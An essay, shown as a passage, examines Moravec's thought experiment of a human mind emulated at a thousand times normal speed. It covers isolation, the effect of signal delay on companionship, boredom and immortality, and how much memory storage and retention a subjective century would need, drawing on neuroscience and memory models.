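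Several of Cannell's readers thought his thinker would go mad. One pointed out that it would wait ten days for somebody to turn a page and a month for them to finish a sentence, and compared its life to years of solitary confinement. This reader wasn't persuaded by the example of reclusive writers, because even famous recluses may shut themselves away for only a few years, which the thinker would experience in a minute or two of ordinary time.

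Cannell and others replied that the thinker could manage with text. One commenter assumed a connection that carries a gigabyte a second, which would seem like a kilobyte a second to a mind running a million times faster. An illustrated textbook would still arrive in under an hour of the thinker's time, faster than anyone can read it. At a factor of 1,000, it would arrive in a few seconds. Email and forums suit people who live at different speeds, since nobody expects an instant answer. Another commenter thought that a fast programmer would stop waiting for colleagues. It would copy the software it cared about onto its own machines, spend months or years of its own time perfecting it, and send everyone a finished version a few minutes later by their clocks.

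There is enough to read, but not enough news. Somebody who finishes a book a week reads about 4,300 in 83 years, which would take up around two gigabytes as plain text. A daily paper, however, comes only once every 2.7 subjective years, so a month's papers have to last a lifetime.

The commenters also suggested slowing down. An emulation could pause its own program whenever it was waiting for an answer, and one reader said he would rather sleep for a few milliseconds than watch a bullet cross the room. This works, but it shortens the mind's subjective time. A mind that is paused for nine-tenths of the month and runs at 1,000 times normal speed for the rest experiences about eight years. Living a subjective century in that month requires a mind that wants to run at full speed throughout and has something to do.

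### What isolation does to people

Cannell's critic had a point about solitary confinement. The United Nations' Nelson Mandela Rules of 2015 prohibit holding a prisoner for more than 15 days in a row without meaningful human contact for 22 hours or more a day. An emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human, with no company at its own speed, reaches that limit in under 22 minutes of ordinary time.

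In *Mental Health Issues in Long-Term Solitary and "Supermax" Confinement* (2003), the psychologist Craig Haney described interviews with 100 randomly chosen prisoners from the isolation unit at Pelican Bay, California. Seventy per cent felt close to a breakdown and 41 per cent reported hallucinations. A single round of interviews can't show how many of them were ill beforehand. In *Solitary Confinement and Risk of Self-Harm Among Jail Inmates* (2014), Fatos Kaba and colleagues examined New York City jail records and found that the 7 per cent of admissions that included solitary accounted for 53 per cent of acts of self-harm. Solitary may not have caused all of that difference, since the jails also sent difficult and disturbed prisoners there.

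The main evidence on the other side is the *One Year Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Effects of Administrative Segregation* (2010), for which Maureen O'Keefe and colleagues followed prisoners in Colorado for a year. On average, the isolated prisoners did not deteriorate more than those in the general prison population. Haney and others have criticised the study because some of the comparison group also spent time in isolation, and because it relied heavily on questionnaires that prisoners may have had reasons not to answer frankly.

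None of these prisoners closely matches an emulation. They lost daylight, exercise and control over their lives as well as company, and most couldn't leave. The patient has a library and a control marked "slow". But no study covers anything close to 83 years. Albert Woodfox, who spent more than 40 years in solitary in Louisiana, came out in 2016 able to write a memoir and lecture about it, but he had been able to talk to men in nearby cells. That time would take the patient about two weeks. I would not bet on an average person doing as well, and the patient's 83 years would be about twice as long.

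Complete loss of the senses is worse than loneliness. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), Moravec writes that a person floating in a dark, silent tank begins to hallucinate after 12 hours, as the mind turns up its amplification in search of a signal. That figure is probably too exact, because people vary a good deal and many find such tanks relaxing for an hour or two. But William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott of McGill University reported something similar in *Effects of Decreased Variation in the Sensory Environment* (1954). They paid students to lie on a bed wearing translucent goggles and padded cuffs. Few lasted more than two or three days, and many saw things that weren't there. At a factor of 1,000, 12 hours pass in 43 seconds. If the surgeon's computer took a minute to connect the patient's new eyes after someone had turned the control to "fast", the patient might already be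 hallucinating.

### Company within thirty kilometres

Other people running at the same speed would relieve a fast mind's isolation, but they would have to live close by. Moravec pointed out in 1992 that even if everything in a computer world speeds up equally, messages between two fixed places still take the same external time, probably travelling at the speed of light. A faster mind does more thinking while it waits, so from the inside the places seem to move apart.

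In symbols,

delay in simulated time = s × d / v

where s is the speed-up factor, d is the distance and v is the speed of the signal. Suppose that one emulation is in London and another in New York, 5,600 kilometres away, and both run at a factor of 1,000. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a message takes 28 milliseconds. To the emulations that is 28 seconds, and an answer can't arrive in less than 56. For two ordinary people to have the same delay by radio, one of them would have to be 8.4 million kilometres away, about 22 times as far as the Moon.

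The two could exchange letters, but they couldn't chat. The International Telecommunication Union advises keeping the delay in each direction of a phone call below about 150 milliseconds, because callers start to interrupt each other when it is longer. At a factor of 1,000, that allows a cable of 30 kilometres, so the patient's friends could live anywhere in the same city. At Cannell's factor of a million, they would have to be within 30 metres.

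In another 2011 essay, Cannell extended this to culture. Before the telegraph, news took so long to cross a continent that languages and customs drifted apart, and he expected the same to happen among very fast minds. Whole cultures might form and break up in different buildings before news of them spread. Some readers objected that a mind with a reason to stay in touch could just wait, as correspondents did in the age of sail. That seems right at a factor of 1,000. Cannell put today's delay for messages around the world at 200 to 300 milliseconds, or three to five minutes of the patient's time, which is too short for a new dialect to develop.

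A community of fast minds would also create its own events. Every month, a thousand emulations running at a factor of 1,000 would have a combined 83,000 years of simulated time in which to write novels and argue with one another. That meets the objection that a month contains only a month's worth of events. The added events would give each member roughly as much to remember as someone in an ordinary town has after 83 years.

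### A world at the same speed

The patient in Moravec's story gets a manufactured body, but Moravec doesn't address how slow that body would seem to a mind running a thousand times faster. Physics limits how quickly a body can fall, swing its arms and walk. If a step takes half a second, the patient has over eight subjective minutes to think about each one. Even a very good robot body would seem almost motionless and slow to respond.

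*Pigs in Cyberspace* describes the alternative, a simulated body in simulated surroundings, which can run as fast as the mind does. Moravec estimated that a human mind fits into less than 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes. He assumed, without deriving the figure, that the body and its immediate environment might take a thousand times as much, for a total of about 10^18 bits, or 125 petabytes. If the thousandfold figure is roughly right, the body and surroundings take as much storage as a memory a thousand times larger than the patient's own, so the century's surroundings might need more storage than its memories.

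Moravec thought an artificial intelligence could do without most of this, because the simulated body is there to keep a human mind sane. He also thought the computer could shrink the simulation by leaving out every detail the inhabitant wouldn't notice, along with the parts of the mind that would have interpreted those details. Emulations might also share a neighbourhood, although his estimate for a city of a million still gives each inhabitant 10^18 bits.

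Making the surroundings change at the right speed is harder than storage. A video game that draws 60 pictures a second would have to draw 60,000 a second for an emulation running 1,000 times faster. One of Cannell's readers thought that hardware that could run a brain that fast could surely handle the graphics, because drawing a picture divides easily into many small jobs. Cannell partly agreed. He described a mind that moves between worlds as its speed changes. At normal speed, it lives in a richly detailed world where it can meet ordinary people. At 1,000 times that speed, it lives in a plainer world with video-game graphics and meets only other fast minds. At a million times, it has only text.

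By that scheme, Moravec's patient would spend the century in a virtual world about as good as a passable video game. The other people in it would matter more than the scenery in making that bearable. Nobody has lived alone in a beautiful virtual landscape for 83 years, but children can amuse themselves together for years in a bare yard.

### Turning down boredom

Moravec worried that a thousandfold speed-up might "simply incapacitate you with boredom", even with company and scenery. He thought boredom was useful because it keeps people from wasting time on fruitless activity, but that it limits their intelligence if it sets in too soon, by shortening their attention. He would have the patient edit the program early on so that boredom sets in later than it does in even the most extreme intellectuals.

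The second change follows from the first, because a patient who doesn't get bored will work on long problems "with sidetracks upon sidetracks" and will need more short-term memory to keep track of them. If you are repairing a radio, you may find that you need to understand its amplifier, which requires some circuit theory, which requires algebra you have forgotten. You then have four unfinished tasks, and you have to remember where you stopped in each to get back to the radio. Nelson Cowan estimated in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) that most adults can hold about four items in short-term memory, so after one more sidetrack you may forget why you were doing the algebra.

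This argument is weaker than the one about long-term memory. A mind running 1,000 times faster with unchanged patience would have the same thoughts as before, each in a thousandth of the time, and a working memory of four items would still be enough for them. The shortage arises only if the mind also becomes more patient. Patient people, such as mathematicians, already deal with it by writing things down, and a fast mind could do the same in a simulated notebook.

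Some of Moravec's examples also suggest that boredom is useful. He imagines the patient reading and pondering an entire etiquette book during an awkward social situation. If the book takes five hours, the patient falls silent for 18 seconds, which probably wouldn't make things less awkward. He also expects fast minds to put what we would call major research efforts into trivial everyday problems. Boredom leads people to replace a faulty toaster. A mind that had given up boredom could spend ten years of simulated time on it, or just under four days of real time.

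### Elina Makropulos and the patient

The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that any such adjustment would be enough for an endless life. In *The Makropulos Case: Reflections on the Tedium of Immortality* (1973), he discussed Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a Karel Čapek play, who took an elixir of life in the sixteenth century. She has been 42 for 300 years and is bored, cold and indifferent to everything, and she refuses another dose and dies.

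Williams thought Elina's fate was more than bad luck. His argument begins with why anyone wants to go on living. Some desires are conditional on being alive, such as wanting breakfast tomorrow if I am going to be here. Others, which he called categorical desires, give a person a reason to stay alive, such as the desire to finish a book or to see one's children grow up. A life is worth continuing as long as it has some of these. He then asked what happens to them over an endless life, and saw two possibilities.

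1. The person's character stays much the same. A particular character can want only so many kinds of thing, so sooner or later everything that could matter to that person has happened, and what remains is repetition. This was Elina's fate.

2. The person's character keeps changing, so that new desires replace the old ones. Then the later life may be full of interest, but it is hard to see why the person who exists now should look forward to it. It doesn't serve anything they currently care about, and it may not even be theirs.

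Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), wondered whether Williams was more easily bored than he was. John Martin Fischer gave the best-known full reply in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994). He argued that some pleasures are self-exhausting. If you climb a mountain to prove that you can, you have no reason to climb it again once you've done it. Other pleasures, such as good food, sex, music and prayer, are repeatable, because having enjoyed them before doesn't stop us wanting them again. Fischer saw no reason why a life that spaces these out sensibly should ever become dull.

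In *Immortality Without Boredom* (2009), Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa criticized the argument's psychology. They distinguished being bored by a particular situation from being habitually bored with everything. Repetition can cause the first, but the second seems to depend more on the person than on how much they have already done. If so, Elina's boredom might have a cause other than her age.

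Critics reply that people already live with a changing character. A twenty-year-old can be fairly sure that she won't have all her present interests at seventy, and she still wants to reach that age. Williams could answer that five thousand years of change is a different matter from fifty. That is plausible, but it concedes that his argument has little force over a single lifetime.

Williams set no date by which boredom must arrive, and he agreed that many people die too early. A forty-year-old who comes out of the first fast month at 123 is much closer to an ordinary old person than to Elina. If the second half of life were already exhausting people's desires, boredom should increase with age. In *Bored in the USA* (2017), Alycia Chin and colleagues had nearly 4,000 American adults report their feelings repeatedly on their phones, and found that younger adults were bored more often. Nobody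 in the study was 123, but the trend counts against expecting boredom at that age. At a factor of 1,000, Elina's 300 years would take about three and a half months, so an emulation that kept running at that speed would reach her age within its first year.

In one respect the patient has a harder time than Elina did. She was bored even though her three centuries brought new music, new countries and new inventions, and the patient gets only one month of outside history in 83 years of experience. Many of Fischer's repeatable pleasures are still available, since a simulated dinner can feel as long as a real one. But without company running at the same speed, the patient would spend those 83 years alone, so boredom would hardly be a fault in the program.

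That is a problem for the plan to turn boredom down. Williams thought Elina's boredom was almost a form of perception, because through it she correctly recognized how little her surroundings still had to offer. Moravec similarly calls boredom a guard against profitless activity. A mind made less prone to boredom might put up with an empty life that it would do better to leave. Delaying boredom slightly seems harmless, as the patience of scholars shows, but I would want the patient to keep enough boredom to reach for the speed control.

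Forgetting is a gentler remedy. An old novel is fresh again once the reader has forgotten the plot, and an old friend's stories improve after a few years' rest. Someone who forgets a detective story in 20 subjective years can be surprised by its ending four times in a month. An empty year may drag while it lasts, however it is remembered, but a year of half-forgotten books need not be empty. Moravec's proposals therefore conflict, because a patient who enlarges long-term memory to hold the century also runs out of fresh pleasures sooner.

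## Landauer's estimate of human memory and what a subjective century would add

How much the patient's long-term memory would need to grow depends on how much people remember in an ordinary life. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), published two years before *Mind Children*, Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research estimated this at about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. A phone with 128 gigabytes of storage holds about a thousand times as much.

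### How Landauer counted

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If you think of a number from 1 to 16, I can always find it with four such questions, so specifying the number takes four bits of information. The size of a memory in bits is the number of these questions it would let you answer.

Ralph Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains that Landauer treated memory as a telephone line that carries information from the past to the future. Landauer analysed experiments, some of them his own, in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and short passages of music. Minutes to days later, the experimenters tested them, often with multiple-choice questions so that even a vague memory would count. Because people can guess some answers, many of the experiments also tested a group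 who hadn't seen or heard the material.

Suppose a sentence has a word missing, and people who have never read the sentence guess the word correctly one time in four. If people who read it yesterday guess correctly half the time, reading has narrowed the choice from four equally likely words to two, and they have retained one bit. Adding up the bits retained over a whole text and dividing by the time spent reading gives a rate in bits per second.

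Pictures seem to call for far more memory. Standing, Conezio and Haber, in *Perception and memory for pictures*, showed people 2,560 photographs for ten seconds each. They then presented pairs of photographs, one old and one new, and people picked the old one more than 90 per cent of the time, even after as long as three days. But this test demands less than it appears to. Imagine that a viewer keeps nothing of each photograph except a random label b bits long. A new photograph will seem familiar if its label happens to match one of the 2,560 in memory, and the chance of that is roughly

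2,560 / 2^b

When both photographs seem familiar, the viewer has to guess and is right half the time. A score of 90 per cent therefore means that about a fifth of the new photographs seem familiar, which requires labels of 13 or 14 bits. That is about 1.4 bits per second over ten seconds of looking. The viewers may well have remembered more than the test measured.

According to Merkle, Landauer found that people remember very close to two bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, this adds up to somewhat more than a billion bits. Landauer also made estimates from measured rates of forgetting and from the amount of information people need for the things they do from memory, and these came to around a billion bits as well.

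The rate is less certain than the agreement suggests. Standing and colleagues found that people did nearly as well when they saw each picture for only one second. The same labels then imply more than ten bits per second, so the estimated rate depends partly on how long the experimenter shows each picture. Merkle thinks the lifetime total is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. He also points out that Landauer didn't measure how much people learn when learning to ride a bicycle, and that the total leaves out working memory. More importantly for the patient, the experimenters supplied all the material, so their results don't show how much people remember of their own thoughts.

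### Counting synapses instead

Others have estimated the brain's capacity from its physical structure. If memories are stored in the strengths of synapses, that capacity should be the number of synapses times the number of bits each can hold.

The best-known measurement of bits per synapse is in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015). They used electron-microscope images of thin slices to reconstruct a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories. Many synapses sit on a spine, a small knob on the receiving neuron's branch, and a larger spine means a stronger synapse. Bartol and colleagues looked for places where one neuron's output fibre formed two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in such a pair have had the same signals on both sides, so any difference in their size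 shows how imprecisely the brain sets synaptic strength.

They found 17 usable pairs in three rats, and the two knobs in each were nearly identical. The typical variation within a pair was about 8 per cent of the average size, whereas the largest knobs in the sample were 60 times the size of the smallest. The number of bits then follows in three steps:

1. With variation of 8 per cent, one size has to be about 17 per cent larger than the next for an observer to tell them apart 69 per cent of the time, a common threshold in perception research.
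2. It takes about 26 steps of 17 per cent to cover a 60-fold range.
3. Picking one of 26 sizes takes log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits.

The sample is small, and the method is sensitive to extreme values. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) show that adding one very large knob from an older study raises the count from 26 sizes to 39. They sorted the knobs from the same tissue into non-overlapping bins and got 24 sizes, or 25 with the large knob. Some sizes are more common than others, which reduces the information to 4.1 bits per synapse.

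The figure also varies within the hippocampus. In an earlier analysis, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues found only five synapse sizes, or two bits, in another part of it. Half an hour after they induced long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses, they found ten. Multiplying a single figure by all the synapses in a human brain is therefore risky, but it is the best anyone can do at present. At 4.7 bits each, 100 trillion synapses would store 470 trillion bits, or 59 terabytes.

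Moravec made a similar calculation in 1998. He allowed one byte per synapse and got 100 terabytes, or 8 × 10^14 bits. That fits his 1992 figure of less than 10^15 bits.

| Source | What it counts | Bits | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | What an adult can be shown to remember | about 10^9 | 125 megabytes |
| Bartol and colleagues, times 10^14 synapses | Distinguishable synapse sizes | 4.7 × 10^14 | 59 terabytes |
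| Samavat and colleagues, times 10^14 synapses | The same, allowing for how common each size is | 4.1 × 10^14 | 51 terabytes |
| Moravec (1998) | One byte per synapse | 8 × 10^14 | 100 terabytes |
| Moravec (1992) | A whole human mind | under 10^15 | under 125 terabytes |

The estimates based on synapse counts differ by at most a factor of about three. Landauer's estimate is several hundred thousand times smaller, and assuming two bits per synapse instead of eight would reduce the others only fourfold.

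### Why the counts are so far apart

Landauer measured what people can recall or recognise, while the synapse counts measure how many states the hardware could be in. A one-terabyte disk has the same capacity whether it contains a library or a thousand copies of the same few letters. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* makes the same distinction for the brain. Someone who could inspect every synapse directly could use every possible state to store something, but a brain has to retrieve its memories through the firing of its neurons, and the amount it can store and safely retrieve is a different quantity. In 2026, *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* described the field as still lacking an established framework for measuring the information in a network's connections, and proposed one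 for a simple kind of model network.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Zheng and Meister, biologists at the California Institute of Technology, give a figure between the two. They argue that people perceive, act and think at about ten bits per second. For example, a fast typist copies out 120 words a minute, or ten letters a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. Another example is the game of Twenty Questions, in which a player thinks of something within a few seconds and an opponent identifies it with about 20 bits' worth of questions.

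The same limit seems to apply to memorising. The world-record holder in one memory contest learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, about five bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds reached about 18 bits per second, but only briefly. Landauer's two bits per second is the rate at which ordinary people retain ordinary material, so his figure is compatible with Zheng and Meister's. At one bit per letter, a 500-word page contains about 2,500 bits. Someone who reads it in two minutes at Landauer's rate retains 240 bits, roughly a tenth.

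Zheng and Meister use their rate of ten bits per second to estimate the most information a brain could contain. At that rate, a person who lived for 100 years without sleeping would take in about 30 billion bits, or just under four gigabytes. The human genome would add at most 0.8 gigabytes, even if every letter influenced the brain's wiring. They compare this total of about five gigabytes with a synaptic capacity that they round to 50 terabytes, ten thousand times larger.

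One objection is that people may absorb a great deal unconsciously. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only near-vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Narrowing the range of orientations from 180 degrees to 40 amounts to only about two bits of information. This shows that a large physical change can hold very little information, but one experiment can't rule out richer kinds of unconscious learning. Chance also makes the brain more complex. Two brains with the same genes and experiences would still grow different synapses, and describing those differences would take many bits, although they are not memories.

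Landauer suspected that the brain's apparently vast spare capacity was in use. He speculated that people can retrieve facts so flexibly and creatively because their brains have far more capacity than their memories take up. If he was right, a brain filled with thousands of times more facts would become worse at finding them.

### The arithmetic of the century

At 16 waking hours a day, 83 years and four months contain about 1.75 billion waking seconds. At Landauer's two bits per second, the patient's month on "fast" produces

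1.75 billion × 2 = 3.5 billion bits

This is about 440 megabytes, less than a compact disc holds. An external year produces a little over five gigabytes. The emulation already needs about 59 terabytes to record its initial synapses, so its first subjective century would add less than a thousandth of one per cent to that.

That case needs the least storage, because it assumes the new memories are as compact as a well-compressed file. If Landauer was right about the spare hardware, the patient's new memories may need to be as spread out and redundant as the old ones. The case needing the most storage is one in which an ordinary life uses up a whole brain, so each additional 83 years needs another brain's worth of synapses.

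| External time on "fast" | Simulated time | At 2 bits per second, 16 hours a day | At 10 bits per second, without sleep | One brain's worth per 83 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 83 years | 0.44 gigabytes | 3.3 gigabytes | 59 terabytes |
| 1 year | 1,000 years | 5.3 gigabytes | 39 gigabytes | 700 terabytes |
| 10 years | 10,000 years | 53 gigabytes | 390 gigabytes | 7,000 terabytes |

The lowest and highest columns differ by a factor of more than 100,000, for the same reason that Landauer's estimate differs from the synapse counts. In the lowest case, the extra long-term memory that Moravec says the patient will need is trivial. In the highest, the patient's memory has to double in the first month and reach thirteen times its original size after a year. Even that much could fit on ordinary disks, which would cost a small fraction of what it costs to run the mind at that speed.

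All the columns assume that the patient keeps everything that enters long-term memory. People don't, and a constant rate of forgetting changes the totals a great deal. If a mind takes in r bits a year and loses a fraction k of its store each year, then after t years it holds

(r / k) × (1 − e^(−kt))

At two bits per second, r is about 42 million bits. If the mind loses 1 per cent of its store a year (an invented figure), it holds about 300 megabytes after 83 years and about 530 megabytes after a thousand, which is the most it will ever hold. Real forgetting slows down as memories get older, so a human store would probably keep growing, but much more slowly than in the table. A mind that is content to forget as people do may therefore need little extra room for its second millennium, and Moravec's enlargement is for a patient who wants to forget less.

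### Two ways to read "a month's worth of events"

Moravec could have used "events" to mean those of the outside world, such as the month's news and a few dozen conversations. A person who takes them in at the ordinary rate retains about 3.5 million bits in a month, or 440 kilobytes, which would fit on a 1980s floppy disk. The patient needs no more storage than that to remember the same events.

Three other things could fill the century: closer observation of the outside world, experiences in a simulated world, and the mind's own thoughts.

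The outside world would give such a mind enough to observe. Zheng and Meister estimate that the human senses gather about a billion bits per second, of which people use ten. A mind running 1,000 times faster could use 10,000 bits per external second, which is a hundred-thousandth of what the senses gather. If a glass fell off a table, the patient could study how the first crack spreads, while an ordinary person would see only the intact glass and then the broken pieces.

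However, the photograph results suggest that this would add less to memory than to observation. People remembered a picture almost as well after viewing it for one second as for ten, so the other nine seconds added little, at least on that test. At a factor of 1,000, a scene that stays still for one external second lasts nearly 17 minutes for the patient. The patient would store most of what there is to remember about it in the first few subjective seconds, and after that would store less than two bits per second.

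A simulated world that runs at the patient's speed doesn't have this problem. Dinner with a friend takes two hours of simulated time and leaves about as much to remember as any other dinner. The figure of 3.5 billion bits fits this kind of century best, because it assumes an ordinary life.

Thoughts are harder to count. A mind that has worked something out from what it knows could work it out again, but a patient who spent ten years on a proof would want to keep the result. Landauer's rate doesn't cover thoughts, but Zheng and Meister's does if they are right that thinking is also limited to ten bits per second. At that rate, a patient who thought at full capacity for all 16 waking hours and never forgot a step would need only about 2.2 gigabytes for the century.

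So Moravec's sentence makes sense only if "events" includes what happens inside the mind and its simulated surroundings. Even then the extra storage is small, unless the patient stores memories as inefficiently as a brain may or wants a complete sensory recording, which people don't have of their first century either. Recording a billion bits per second through every waking hour would take about 220 petabytes without compression, some 3,700 times the capacity of the brain's synapses.

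### A megabyte for every million instructions

Under Moravec's 1998 rule that memory keeps pace with processing speed, in brains as in computers, a patient running 1,000 times faster would have 100 billion megabytes of memory, or a thousand brains' worth. That is far more than the patient would need for a single month outside. Even if the patient filled one brain's worth every 83 years of simulated time, the memory would last 83,000 simulated years, or 83 years outside.

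The rule doesn't really apply to the patient, though, because Moravec bases it on what suits human users. Dividing a computer's memory by its speed gives roughly the time the machine takes to go through its whole memory once. With one megabyte for every million instructions per second, that time is one second. With much more memory a machine feels sluggish to its users, and with much less it feels fast but can run only small programs. Moravec adds that machines built for faster jobs, such as video processors and the controllers of high-performance aircraft, have much less memory for their speed.

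An emulation running 1,000 times faster than life, with its original memory, could go through all of that memory in a thousandth of a second. The patient would still experience this as one second, so the ratio of memory to speed is unchanged in the patient's own time and gives no reason to add memory.

### People who remember every day

A few people forget much less than most, which suggests that a nearly full memory is not why ordinary people forget most of their days. If it were, the patient would run out of room soon after the operation. In *A Case of Unusual Autobiographical Remembering* (2006), Elizabeth Parker, Larry Cahill and James McGaugh described a woman, AJ, who, given almost any date since her teens, could say what day of the week it was and what she had done. They could check many of her answers against her diaries. Researchers now call this highly superior autobiographical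 memory and have found dozens of other people with it.

These people don't seem to have a larger memory in general. Aurora LePort and colleagues studied eleven of them in 2012 and found that they were no better than others at repeating strings of digits. For *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory* (2016), LePort and colleagues asked people about events from a week, a month, a year and ten years before. Those with superior memory recalled no more events than others from the previous week, but more from the older periods. They therefore seem to form memories at the normal rate and forget them more slowly.

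In *False Memories in Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory Individuals* (2013), Lawrence Patihis and colleagues found that people with this kind of memory were as easy to mislead as others about details of things they had seen, so their memories aren't recordings either. There is even less evidence for photographic memory. Zheng and Meister point out that people who could memorise a page at a glance should win every memory contest, but nobody wins that way. They also consider an artist who draws whole cities after a helicopter flight. Even if he got 1,000 buildings right, each in one of 1,000 possible styles, he would have learned only about four bits per second.

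AJ and the others are good evidence that an ordinary brain has room for more days than most people keep, but weaker evidence that it has room for another 83 years, because the extra days take up so little space. Suppose someone with superior memory keeps 50 more details of each day than other people do, and each detail takes 20 bits, enough to pick out one thing from a million. Over 40 years that adds about 15 million bits, which is less than 2 per cent of Landauer's estimate of a billion bits, and less than a person stores in one year of ordinary life at two bits per second.

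The difference may also have little to do with storage capacity. LePort and colleagues found that people with superior memory tend to be somewhat obsessive, and that the more obsessive among them recalled events more consistently. They may remember their days by going over them repeatedly. A fast mind with plenty of free time could do the same, although AJ found her memories exhausting. But nobody with this ability has lived much beyond an ordinary lifespan, so their cases can't show whether a second century of memories would start to overwrite the first.

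## Benna and Fusi's model of memory: how large a network must be to keep a century

A brain keeps all its memories in the same synapses, so each new memory changes some that already hold old ones. A person can therefore lose a memory long before the brain runs out of capacity in bits, unlike a computer disk, which can add files without changing old ones until it is full. Whether the patient would still remember the operation after a subjective century depends on retention time, which is how long a person can recall a memory before later ones overwrite it.

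Engineers ran into this problem around 1990. According to *Memory capacity of neural network models* (Fusi, 2021), a team under the physicist Daniel Amit was trying to build a memory network on an electronic chip. Keeping each synapse in its state was easy, but new memories overwrote old ones so fast that the network could store practically nothing. Theorists of the 1980s had missed this because their model synapses could grow stronger or weaker without limit. Such a synapse adds up every change, so an old memory's contribution never disappears. Real synapses have a limited range, with perhaps 26 distinguishable sizes according to Bartol and colleagues' measurements in rats.

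### Synapses with two states

The simplest realistic synapse is either weak or strong. Suppose a network has N of them. Each memory is a random pattern that requires some synapses to be strong and the rest weak, and each synapse makes the required change with probability q. The network stores a memory of the operation, followed by t other memories.

1. At first about qN synapses carry the memory of the operation.
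2. Each of them escapes change by the next memory with probability 1 − q, and escapes all t of them with probability (1 − q)^t, which is close to e^(−qt) when q is small. The signal that remains is therefore about qN × e^(−qt).
3. The later memories also leave random changes, some of which happen to match the pattern of the operation. The size of these chance matches varies by about √N, as the number of heads does in N coin tosses. This is the noise.

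Dividing the signal by the noise gives

signal-to-noise ratio = q√N × e^(−qt)

Theorists usually count a memory as lost when this ratio falls to 1, which happens after

t = ln(q√N) / q

memories. With a million synapses and q = 0.1, the ratio starts at 100 and reaches 1 after about 46 memories. With a billion synapses it takes about 81. A network a thousand times larger doesn't even remember twice as long.

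To express memory lifetimes in units of time, Fusi, Drew and Abbott (2005), in *Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories*, estimated how often a synapse could change. If two connected neurons each fire twice a second at random, they fire within 50 milliseconds of each other, close enough together to alter the synapse between them, about once every five seconds. If the synapse changes every time, a million synapses hold a memory for about 30 seconds and a billion for about a minute. In an emulation running 1,000 times faster, that minute would take 60 milliseconds of outside time.

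Amit and Fusi (1994), in *Learning in Neural Networks with Material Synapses*, called this kind of memory a palimpsest, after the parchments that scribes scraped and wrote over. They found that its capacity can be as low as the logarithm of the network's size unless the way the network learns is adjusted to suit that size. One such adjustment is to make q smaller. Retention is longest, at √N/e memories, when q = e/√N, where e is about 2.72. With this value of q and one opportunity every five seconds, a million synapses keep a memory for half an hour and a billion for 16 hours.

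Slower learning makes every memory faint from the start. At this value of q the initial signal-to-noise ratio is only 2.7, however many synapses there are, whereas people's fresh memories are usually vivid. Giving each synapse more than two strengths multiplies retention time by at most the square of the number of strengths. For 26 strengths that is a factor of 676, which would let a billion synapses keep a memory for about ten hours instead of a minute, but retention would still grow only as the logarithm of N. The gain also largely disappears unless strengthening and weakening are almost exactly balanced.

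### The cascade model

Fusi, Drew and Abbott proposed that a single synapse could be both quick and slow to change. In their cascade model, a synapse has only two strengths, but each strength has a series of hidden states that are progressively harder to leave. The chance of switching strength is 1 in the top state, a half in the next, then a quarter, and so on. If experience keeps pushing a strong synapse to strengthen, it moves down the series and becomes harder to weaken. When a push to weaken it succeeds, the synapse switches to the top state of the weak series.

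At any moment, then, some synapses are ready to take up a fresh memory while others protect old ones. The old memory fades quickly at first and then more and more slowly. If the signal-to-noise ratio starts near √N and falls as 1/t^k, it reaches 1 when

t = N^(1/(2k))

In the 2005 simulations k was about 3/4, so retention grew as N^(2/3). A million synapses kept a memory for about 14 hours and a billion for almost 60 days, which Fusi and colleagues thought reasonable for unremarkable everyday events. In his later review, Fusi gives the decay as 1/t, which means retention grows only as the square root of N. Even then, the cascade has a large advantage over slowed two-state synapses, because its new memories are initially almost as strong as those in the fastest-learning synapses.

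### Benna and Fusi's beakers

Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, describe a model synapse that does much better. The paper appeared in a journal the following year, and the model is usually called the 2016 model. It treats each synapse as a row of beakers joined by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker represents the strength of the synapse. Pouring liquid into this beaker strengthens the synapse, and removing liquid weakens it. The other beakers represent slower chemical processes that have no direct effect on the neurons.

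If u_k is how far the level in beaker k is above or below normal, C_k the beaker's area and g_k the width of the tube to the next one, then

C_k × du_k/dt = g_(k−1) × (u_(k−1) − u_k) + g_k × (u_(k+1) − u_k)

Liquid therefore flows from the beaker with the higher level to the one with the lower level, and can go either way. A new memory raises the level in the first beaker, and some of the liquid drains into the slower ones. When later memories disturb the first beaker, the slower ones push its level back towards where it was. In the cascade model, information in the stubborn states is safe but has less influence on the other states. Benna and Fusi attribute most of their improvement to the flow back from the slower beakers.

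In a row of identical beakers, the extra liquid spreads like heat along a metal rod. After t steps it has reached about √t beakers, so the level in the first has fallen to about 1/√t. This is close to the slowest fading possible, because a synapse's strength is the sum of all its past changes, each reduced according to its age, and if they faded any more slowly the sum would grow without limit.

A synapse made of identical beakers would need nearly 6,000 of them to keep a memory through 33 million later ones. Benna and Fusi got almost the same result with far fewer by making each beaker twice as large as the one before and each tube half as wide. The slowest process then takes about 2^(2m+1) steps, where m is the number of beakers, so twelve beakers are enough for 33 million memories. With fading at 1/√t, k is 1/2 in the formula above and retention grows almost in proportion to N. The exact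 result is N/log N. For a human brain of 100 trillion synapses, Benna and Fusi estimate an improvement over earlier models by a factor of almost ten million.

### Keeping a month, and keeping a year

In all these models, memories fade because new ones arrive, not because time passes, so an emulation that thinks 1,000 times faster also forgets 1,000 times faster. At the end of the first month on "fast", the patient's operation is as remote as an event 83 years ago is for anyone else, which is about as far back as a hundred-year-old looks to remember being 17.

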